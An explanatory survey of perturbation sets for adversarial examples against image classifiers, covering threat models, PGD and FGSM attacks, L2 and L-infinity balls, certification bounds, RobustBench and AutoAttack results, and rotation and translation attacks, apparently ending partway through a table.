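# Perturbation sets for adversarial examples: L2, L-infinity, rotation, Wasserstein and learned sets, and how to choose among them

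## What a perturbation set is and what a robustness claim depends on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within some limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that neural networks gave photographs new labels after changes that a person could hardly see. The limit is necessary because an unlimited alteration could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a classifier that then answered "dog" would be correct. The perturbation set is the collection of alterations that count, and any claim that a classifier is robust depends on it.

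Most work on these sets concerns images. A computer stores a greyscale image as one number per pixel, here from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image as three numbers per pixel. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a vector x of 784 values between 0 and 1. A classifier takes x and returns a predicted label, which is right if it equals the correct label y. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the average of a loss function L(θ, x, y) over the training images. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

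A low average error reveals little about the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, and about half still got the right label. Deliberately chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, a small fraction of that noise, reduced accuracy to zero. Random testing also misses rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Researchers therefore search for the worst alteration instead of sampling alterations at random.

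### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides attacks by the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. Some applications need an even narrower goal. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious files that pass as harmless and may not care about harmless files flagged as malicious.

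An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, with full access to the model and its defences, to no-box, with no direct access. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing is the most common choice because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. Carlini and colleagues also recommend it on the principle, borrowed from cryptography, that a defender cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. The defender may still keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as the random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction.

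The last part, the permitted changes, is given by the perturbation set S(x), which contains every changed version of x that the attacker is allowed to submit. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) instead describes it as the set of examples that people consider equivalent to x. The two sets may differ, because the first depends on what the attacker can do and the second on what the image means to people.

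Both descriptions assume a starting input x. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists five situations, only two of which meet this assumption. In those two, the attacker is given an image and must either change it undetectably or change it in any way that preserves its content. In the other three, the attacker can submit any input that looks real, any input that carries some required content, or any input at all. A spammer who only needs to get some advertisement past a filter has no original message to perturb, so no choice of S(x) describes that attack.

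Where S(x) does apply, a defender has to state it before anyone can refute the claim. Suppose a defence promises correct answers for all changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5. An attacker then causes an error with a change that alters no pixel value by more than 0.1 but has a length above 1.5. Under the rule that Carlini and colleagues set out, the attacker has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defence. For the same reason, a success rate under one threat model cannot be compared directly with a rate under another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, repeats this warning for attacks on such systems.

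### Attack and training as one problem

With S(x) fixed, the attacker's task is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x).

The defender wants parameters for which even this maximum stays low:

minimise over θ the average, over images and labels (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in S(x) ].

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max objective the field's common framework. An attack searches for the inner maximum. Adversarial training attempts to solve the full min-max problem by running an attack on each batch of training images, then adjusting θ to lower the loss on the altered images.

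The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, write it in a form that fits many kinds of set. The attack starts at x or at a random point of S(x), then repeats two operations.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells how fast the loss rises as each value rises. Among all moves up to a chosen size, take the one that this gradient predicts will raise the loss most.
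2. If the result lies outside S(x), replace it with the nearest point of S(x), measured by Euclidean distance. This is the projection.

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.40, 0.60), and the attacker can change each by at most 0.10. If the loss rises with the first pixel and falls with the second, a step of 0.07 per pixel leads to (0.47, 0.53), which is inside the set. A second step in the same direction leads to (0.54, 0.46), which is outside the set, so the projection brings it back to (0.50, 0.50). For another set, only the step rule and the projection in the loop change. The projection is trivial here because it only trims each value to its permitted range, but it is a hard optimisation problem for Wasserstein balls, which limit how much pixel brightness moves and how far.

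The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends on the attack used to generate its training examples. In an early version, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, this training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained with FGSM using large permitted changes adapted to the narrow range of images FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

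### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

Robust accuracy is the share of test images x for which the model classifies every member of S(x) correctly. It usually can't be computed exactly for a neural network, because that would require solving the inner maximisation exactly. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that an attack gives a lower bound on the model's worst-case risk, which is equivalent to an upper bound on its robust accuracy. If an attack finds a misclassified member of S(x), the image is certainly not robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded.

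Mądry and colleagues' figures for their two adversarially trained networks show how far the bound can fall as the attack gets stronger. The second network classifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each column uses a single model and perturbation set.

| Attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
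| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points, since even 45.8% is only an upper bound.

A certificate is a proof that no member of S(x) changes the prediction, including members that a search would miss. Most practical proof methods are conservative. They replace what the network can do with a larger, simpler set of possibilities and check that set instead. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a loose certificate can fail on an image for which the model is robust. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

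Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean test images correctly. An attack breaks 30 of the 90, and a certificate covers 45. Robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%. The remaining 15 correctly classified images are undecided because they were neither broken nor certified. A stronger attack that breaks 5 more lowers the upper bound to 55%, and a tighter proof could raise the lower bound. The two numbers bound the same quantity only if the attack and the proof used the same S(x).

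Randomized smoothing was the first certification method to work on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes. It classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the majority label. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority keeps it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the leading label wins at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, no change of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed length is about 1.16. Because p must be estimated by sampling, they drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance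 of a wrong certificate. On ImageNet they certified 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5, with a model whose clean accuracy was 67%. From the vote shares alone, Gaussian noise certifies exactly a Euclidean ball and nothing larger, so the user cannot choose the shape of the set.

### Two ways for a set to be wrong

Neither bound shows whether S(x) was the right set. S(x) can omit changes an attacker can make, and it can include images whose correct label is no longer y (label-changing members).

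The second fault matters because the formula above gives every x′ the label of the original x. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to requesting labels for new points, except that a rule copying the label from a nearby image replaces the human labeller. If the copied label is wrong, the model learns an error during training, and a correct answer counts as a failure during testing.

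One set can have both faults. The example here is adapted from a six-pixel picture that Wong and colleagues use to show how differently two measures of distance treat a shift and a greying. Suppose each image is a strip of six pixels, labelled "mark" if one pixel stands out and "blank" if all are equal. Let x = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is a mark, and let S(x) contain every strip whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixel of x by at most 0.5.

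- The strip (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) is the same mark moved by one pixel. Two of its values differ from x by 1, so S(x) leaves it out, although an attacker who nudges the camera can produce it.
- The strip (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) differs from x by exactly 0.5 everywhere, so S(x) contains it. Its correct label is "blank".

Changing the radius, which determines the set's size, doesn't fix this because the problem is the set's shape. The radius must be below 0.5 to exclude the grey strip but at least 1 to include the moved mark, and at radius 1, S(x) contains every possible strip.

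Mądry and colleagues mention a case similar to the grey strip, in which an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy on images whose pixels the attacker could change by up to 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most about a tenth of the images. The earlier paper reported 70% because it tested only with FGSM, which was too weak an attack to show this.

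### How small norm balls became the default

The set in the toy example is a norm ball, which contains all the images within a fixed distance of x, where a norm measures the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change with the smallest Euclidean length (the L2 norm) that gave the image a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They assumed that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows. They did not fix a radius because they were minimising the length.

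Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size of the perturbation and looked for the one that most increased the classifier's loss. They measured size by the largest change to any pixel value, the L-infinity norm, because a digital image usually stores each value in 8 bits and discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no reason to react to changes below that precision. This argument supports only very small radii. Their MNIST experiments used a radius of 0.25, about sixty times the precision limit. They justified this size separately, by observing that the digits are almost purely black and white and that people can still read them after such changes.

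By 2017 the norm ball had become a conventional choice of perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues wrote that the set S should capture perceptual similarity, but they left richer notions of similarity to future work and used the L-infinity ball because others had recently studied it. Their radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

Few researchers defend the norm-ball convention as realistic. Zhao calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity", and values it for making the attacker's power explicit and reproducible. Gilmer and colleagues object that people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches already get past automated filters with large, obvious changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-ball threat model is highly limited but keep it as an exercise. They argue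 that a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That inference is sound when the realistic attacker can also make the small changes. Someone who can only tilt the camera cannot set pixel values one by one, so a model might withstand every tilt but fail inside the ball. Robustness inside a norm ball does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, and Carlini and colleagues do not claim that it does.

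## L-infinity and L2 balls

Write δ = x′ − x for the change to an image x that has d values between 0 and 1. Its L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest |δᵢ|, and its L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the δᵢ². The two balls of radius ε around x are then:

- L-infinity ball: all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i;
- L2 ball: all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

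For an image of two pixels, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L2 ball is a disc, and the condition on x′ᵢ cuts off any part that is not a valid image. Under L-infinity, an attacker can change every value by up to ε at once, whereas under L2 a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. Most of the differences between the two sets follow from this.

### The steepest step

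At each step of PGD, the attacker looks for the move δ that raises the loss most, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ α, where α is the step size. For small δ, the loss rises by approximately g · δ, where g is the gradient, so the attacker maximises g · δ. The maximum is α times the dual norm of g.

Under L-infinity, each δᵢ can range from −α to α whatever the others do. The product gᵢδᵢ is then at most α|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has full size and the same sign as gᵢ. Adding up over all values gives

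δ = α · sign(g), with a gain of α‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the |gᵢ|. The dual of L-infinity is therefore L1.

Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the direction of g. This gives

δ = α · g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of α‖g‖₂,

so L2 is its own dual.

Suppose the gradient is g = (3, −4) and the step size is α = 0.1. The L-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by about 0.7. The L2 step is (0.06, −0.08) and raises it by about 0.5. The L-infinity step moves both pixels equally far, although the loss depends more on the second, because moving the first pixel less would not let the second move further. FGSM takes one L-infinity step with α = ε. PGD takes many smaller steps because g · δ approximates the change in loss well only near the point where the attacker computed g.

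### Returning to the ball

Suppose a step leads to a point z outside the ball. For L-infinity, the nearest permitted image has

x′ᵢ = zᵢ, trimmed to the interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε).

This is exact, even with the pixel range included, because both limits apply to each value separately and the squared distance to z is a sum with one term per value.

For L2, ignoring the pixel range for a moment, the projection shrinks the change without turning it:

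x′ = x + ε(z − x)/‖z − x‖₂ if ‖z − x‖₂ > ε, and x′ = z otherwise.

A common shortcut is to shrink the change to length ε and then trim each value to the range from 0 to 1. The result always lies in the ball, since trimming only moves values closer to x, but it is not always the nearest permitted image. For example, if x = (0.9, 0.5), ε = 0.5 and z = (1.7, 1.1), shrinking gives (1.3, 0.8) and trimming gives (1.0, 0.8), which is only 0.32 from x. The permitted image nearest to z is about (1.0, 0.99), which is 0.5 from x. A program can find it by dividing every change by 1 + λ, trimming, and adjusting λ by bisection until the length of the trimmed change equals ε. This takes a few more passes over the image but still little compute.

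### What the usual radii permit

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The usual radii are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the change has L2 length (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 radius. If the attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.5 evenly, each value changes by 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Within the same L2 radius, the attacker could instead change a single value by 0.5, half its full range, or change 254 values, about 8% of the total, by 8/255 each.

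Neither ball contains the other. Every change δ satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞. If we ignore the pixel range, an L2 ball around a CIFAR-10 image therefore fits inside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 only if its radius is at most 0.031, and encloses it only if its radius is at least 1.74. The table applies both limits to some simple changes of a CIFAR-10 image, assuming that no pixel value reaches the end of its range.

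| Change | Largest change to a value | L2 length | In the L-infinity ball (8/255)? | In the L2 ball (0.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grain, every value changed by 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| Stronger grain, every value changed by 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| A patch of 4 × 4 pixels changed by 18/255 | 18/255 | 0.49 | no | yes |
| One colour value changed by 127/255 | 127/255 | 0.50 | no | yes |
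| Whole image brighter by a tenth of the range | 25.5/255 | 5.54 | no | no |
| A sticker of 5 × 5 pixels, values changed by half the range | 127.5/255 | 4.33 | no | no |
| A black-and-white edge of full height moved by one pixel | 255/255 | 9.80 | no | no |

The L-infinity ball includes changes that add a faint texture over the whole image, while the L2 ball includes changes that add a fainter texture or a visible mark in one place. Both exclude a slightly moved edge, which a viewer would hardly notice but which is further from the original than anything else in the table.

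The usual ImageNet crop of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 length of about 388 (√150,528) times that amount, so a full L-infinity change of 4/255, the usual radius for ImageNet, has L2 length 6.09. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.33/255. This is about a third of a brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding the image to 8 bits would erase it. The same L2 radius still allows a single value to change by half its range. As images grow, a fixed L2 radius becomes stricter for spread-out changes but not for concentrated ones.

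No single factor converts L2 radii between image sizes. If each pixel of a 32 × 32 image becomes a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels, a noise pattern on the image looks the same and keeps its L-infinity norm, but its L2 norm grows sevenfold. An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet for a pattern that fills the image, but still to 0.5 for a change to one pixel of the full-size image.

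A network trained to be robust inside a ball can perform worse outside it than an ordinarily trained one. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and library of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports an example with simulated fog, which changes images far more than either ball permits. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinarily trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained for L-infinity robustness classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

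### L1 and L0

The L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes. Because the dual of L1 is L-infinity, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient, and L1 attacks tend to produce a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks need these large changes. They kept the total budget, 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, and added a cap on the change to any single value. Their projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero, and trims the rest to the cap and the pixel range. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%, and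 every image it then produced also lay inside the usual L-infinity ball. The cap has to be applied during the search, since trimming a finished perturbation lowered success by up to 88 percentage points more. In one case, adding a cap raised success from 63.5% to 67.3%. Because the capped set lies inside the uncapped one, the uncapped search must have missed some errors in its own set. Adversarially trained models varied more, and no single cap suited all of them.

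The L0 limit allows at most k values to change, or in a common variant k pixels, and each change can be any size within the pixel range. Keeping the k largest changes and undoing the rest gives a quick projection, but the set is not convex because the average of two permitted images can differ from x in 2k values. An attacker has to choose which values to change, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 10 out of 3,072, so attacks are less settled than for L2 and L-infinity. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack on few pixels with an established combination of several such attacks. Over a set of CIFAR-10 models, the new attack broke 455 cases that the combination missed, and the combination broke 263 that the new attack missed, so using either one alone would have overstated robust accuracy.

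### Why these two sets dominate

L-infinity and L2 balls are popular largely because they are convenient. The steps and projections above take a few operations per value, so an attack takes little more computation than the gradients it needs, and adversarial training can run one on every batch. The gradient attacks also work very well. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) gives the example of defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the attack success rate to 0.5%. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, then succeeded every time.

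Norms also make it possible to prove robustness. One kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that a network's output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen prove that if a classifier tolerates a shift of ε in the output of such a network, the combined model tolerates a shift of ε/L in the image. Computing the smallest valid L exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers. Their training method checks the Lipschitz bound only at sampled points, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical.

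Randomized smoothing, the other route, depends heavily on the choice of norm. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists what different kinds of noise can certify. With Gaussian noise, the certified L-infinity radius is the certified L2 radius divided by √d, which is half the side of the largest cube that fits inside the L2 ball. The L2 radius of 1.16 from the earlier example, with its 99% vote share, converts to an L-infinity radius of a little over 5/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.76/255 on ImageNet. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet with the same vote share would take noise of standard deviation 2.6 instead of 0.5, which would obscure the image because pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

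Hong and colleagues use a different amount of noise for each pixel, which certifies a stretched region instead of a ball, wider in directions with more noise. The largest ball inside this region has radius σR, where σ is the smallest multiplier applied to any pixel's noise and R is the radius that equal noise on every pixel would give at the same vote share. Reporting only this radius leaves out most of the certified region.

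Researchers use the customary radii more to keep results comparable than because of evidence about attackers. After Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, later papers used the same radius so that their results could be compared with earlier ones. A few used 0.031, about 7.9/255, and an early version of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from late 2020, marks those entries with a note. By 2021, RobustBench's most commonly reported test was CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021).

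The radii of 0.5 for L2 and 4/255 for ImageNet have a shorter record. The oldest entries under both in the benchmark's tables date from 2019 and include networks that came with the Robustness software library. Croce and colleagues say they began with L-infinity and L2 because these were the most studied settings. That is a reasonable way to start a leaderboard, but it does not show that an attacker would stop at 0.5, or that a change of 8/255 preserves what a person sees, which takes experiments with human labellers to establish.

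### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

A shared radius is not enough for a fair comparison if each defender chooses the attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes that choice. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- two variants of PGD adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a ratio of differences between class scores, which does not change when a model multiplies all its scores by a constant;
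- a third attack looks for the nearest point at which the predicted label changes;
- a fourth alters random squares of the image and uses only the model's outputs, so it still works where gradients carry no information.

In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. The first PGD variant made the model misclassify 19 of those 46, and the second, which ran only on the remaining 27, added one more. Together they reduced robust accuracy to 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

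Khan and colleagues report that Croce and Hein retested 49 defences and found that all but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had claimed. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 percentage points for eight. On the RobustBench leaderboard of late 2020, three published defences with clean accuracy between 89% and 94% had robust accuracy below 0.3%.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models their benchmark tests. They accept a model only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its predictions involve no randomness, and it does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness. The rule against randomness also excludes randomized smoothing, which has provable robustness guarantees. For each accepted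 model, they aim to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, including results from attacks tailored to that defence.

These were the top entries in the benchmark's library of models as of May 2026. The full leaderboard has a few more.

| Test | Leading model | Year of paper | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
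| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

A network with ordinary training scores 0.00% in all three tests. The runner-up in the third row has 59.56%, only six images behind the leader on the 5,000 images used in the benchmark's ImageNet evaluation.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) draws on the same leaderboard but gives a different order. It puts models built with a method called MeanSparse first in all three tests, with robust accuracies of 75.28%, 87.28% and 62.12%. Croce and colleagues list what appear to be the same models, with matching architectures and clean accuracies, at 73.10%, 84.33% and 58.92%. A stronger attack on MeanSparse would explain the lower figures, though Bunzel does not discuss the difference. There is some reason to expect such an attack, because MeanSparse modifies a network's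 internal features after training and *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an attack designed around that modification. That attack reduced accuracy further than ordinary PGD did, though the defence kept a clear part of its benefit. Since both sets of figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, the lower ones are safer to cite.

Bunzel notes in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Developers have to submit their models, so stronger ones may exist elsewhere. Progress on the main CIFAR-10 test was steady but slowing up to 2024. A network from Mądry and colleagues' paper stands at 44.04%, the best entry in late 2020 reached 65.87%, and the best in 2024 reached 73.71%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) attributes recent records on CIFAR-10 to 50 million additional training images, a thousand times the original training set, and recent records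 on ImageNet to larger models. Both changes require a lot of compute, and neither concerns the perturbation set.

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images, and the loss differs between the balls. Bunzel compared the benchmark's models with ordinarily trained networks. Where a published figure existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images for L-infinity, 4.0 points for L2, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The L2 average rests on only nine models. Bunzel attributes the smaller L2 loss to a weaker threat. That explanation fits changes spread over the whole image, where the L2 radius of 0.5 is less than a third of the L2 length of 1.74 that the L-infinity ball allows. It does not fit changes to a few values, where the L2 attacker is much stronger.

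### From one ball to the other

On CIFAR-10, the L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the L-infinity ball of radius 2.3/255, so a model that withstands every change in the first also withstands every change in the second. The largest L2 ball inside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of only 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 radius. On ImageNet, L2 robustness at radius 0.5 guarantees L-infinity robustness only up to 0.33/255. Whether robustness extends beyond these limits depends on the model.

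To a first approximation, an L-infinity attacker can raise a CIFAR-10 model's loss by (8/255)‖g‖₁ and an L2 attacker by 0.5‖g‖₂, so comparing these dual-norm estimates indicates which ball is the greater danger to the model. If the gradient has equal size on k values and is zero elsewhere, ‖g‖₁ equals √k‖g‖₂, and the two attackers are evenly matched at k = 254. A model is therefore more exposed to L-infinity changes if it reacts slightly to many values, and to L2 changes if it reacts strongly to a few. Training against L-infinity attacks pushes ‖g‖₁ down, which a network can do by relying on fewer values. This may be one reason why protection in one ball does not fully transfer to the other, although real gradients are less uniform than this example and real attacks take many steps.

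Few measurements express the loss in robust accuracy as a single number. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard under several norms and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. With a gap of that size, a reported robust accuracy of about 65% would fall to just over 40% when the attacker can choose the norm. Training on unions of norm balls addresses this situation. The 23.5-point figure needs an independent check, however, because the same paper lists one of its models at 64.58% robust accuracy, while the benchmark's own table lists that model at 60.73%.

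## Rotations, translations and smooth deformations

A camera that tilts or slips slightly changes where things appear in an image, while their colours stay the same. Norm balls measure this badly because they compare values at fixed positions. The simplest perturbation set for such changes has three parameters, an angle θ and two shifts δu and δv. If the centre of the image is (0, 0), whatever was at (u, v) moves to

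u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The set S(x) contains every image this rule produces when θ, δu and δv are within stated limits. These limits replace a radius.

The new positions rarely coincide with pixels, so a program works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it computes which point of the old image belongs there and blends the four pixels around that point. If the point lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down between them, bilinear interpolation gives

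(1 − a)(1 − b)·(top left) + a(1 − b)·(top right) + (1 − a)b·(bottom left) + ab·(bottom right).

Some points fall outside the old image, so a padding rule has to supply their values, and each rule gives a different S(x). The usual rule fills the gap with black, and another mirrors the image at its border. A third first places the image on a larger black canvas so that nothing gets cut off.

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Its rotated and shifted versions form a curved three-dimensional surface, while a norm ball extends in every direction.

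### A white square moves by one pixel

Take a white square of 10 × 10 pixels on a black colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, and move it one pixel to the right. Ten pixels on the left turn black and ten on the right turn white. With three colour values per pixel, 60 values flip between 0 and 1. The L-infinity size of this change is 1, the largest possible, and its L2 length is √60, or about 7.75. These are about 32 and 15 times the usual radii of 8/255 and 0.5. (The Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far brightness moves, is small for the same shift.)

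Shifting this square by a fraction s of a pixel changes each of the same 60 values by s. The L-infinity ball therefore contains shifts of up to about 1/32 of a pixel, and the L2 ball contains shifts of up to about 1/15.

The example also shows how the surface bends. A second one-pixel step changes a different 60 values, so it is at right angles to the first. After three steps the image is √180, or 13.4, from the original, whereas three steps in a straight line would cover 23.2. The set is also not convex, because the image halfway between the original and a two-pixel shift has a square with two grey columns on each side, which no shift of the original can produce.

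### Grid search against gradients

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how well ordinary classifiers withstand perturbations from this set. They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet), and padded the images with black. Rotation can move pixels near the borders much farther than these shifts do. At 30°, a corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 image moves by about 11 pixels.

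They compared three ways of searching the set:

- a grid search tries 5 values for each shift and 31 angles, or 775 combinations;
- a worst-of-10 search draws ten random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss;
- a gradient search runs 200 steps of PGD on the three parameters, which is possible because bilinear interpolation is differentiable, and trims each parameter to its range.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each search.

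| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps found about as many errors as a single random draw. The gradient attack, which is standard for norm balls, would have put the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 63%, while grid search put it at 3%. Even the grid result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the search doesn't test transformations between grid points, which are 2° apart in angle and, on the small images, 1.5 pixels apart in each shift.

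Engstrom and colleagues traced the failure of gradients to the shape of the loss. They plotted it against the angle and a horizontal shift and found many local maxima with low values, and on MNIST also large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. PGD stops at the nearest maximum. This does little harm inside a norm ball, because PGD can adjust thousands of values and the maxima it reaches tend to have similar losses. With only three parameters, PGD has few ways to get past a poor maximum. The angles that fool a network also do not form one interval, so the network may fail, recover and fail again as the image turns.

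However, having so few parameters makes exhaustive search practical. The grid needs 775 classifications per image, while trying five levels for every value of a CIFAR-10 image would need 5 to the power of 3,072. The attacker also needs no access to the model's internals. A worst-of-10 attack submits ten images chosen in advance and reads the model's predictions.

Much of the loss in accuracy comes from combining shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2% under shifts alone, 24.7% under rotations alone and 2.8% under both together. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 89.8%, 71.0% and 26.0%. Testing each transformation separately would therefore have missed most of the MNIST failures.

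### Training against rotations and shifts

The obvious defence is data augmentation, which applies a random rotation and shift to each training image. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with adversarial training that uses the worst-of-10 search as its attack. This adversarial training takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the grid search.

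| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% → 26.0% | 92.6% → 2.8% | 76.0% → 31.4% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 98.7% → 1.2% | 80.2% → 6.0% | not tested |
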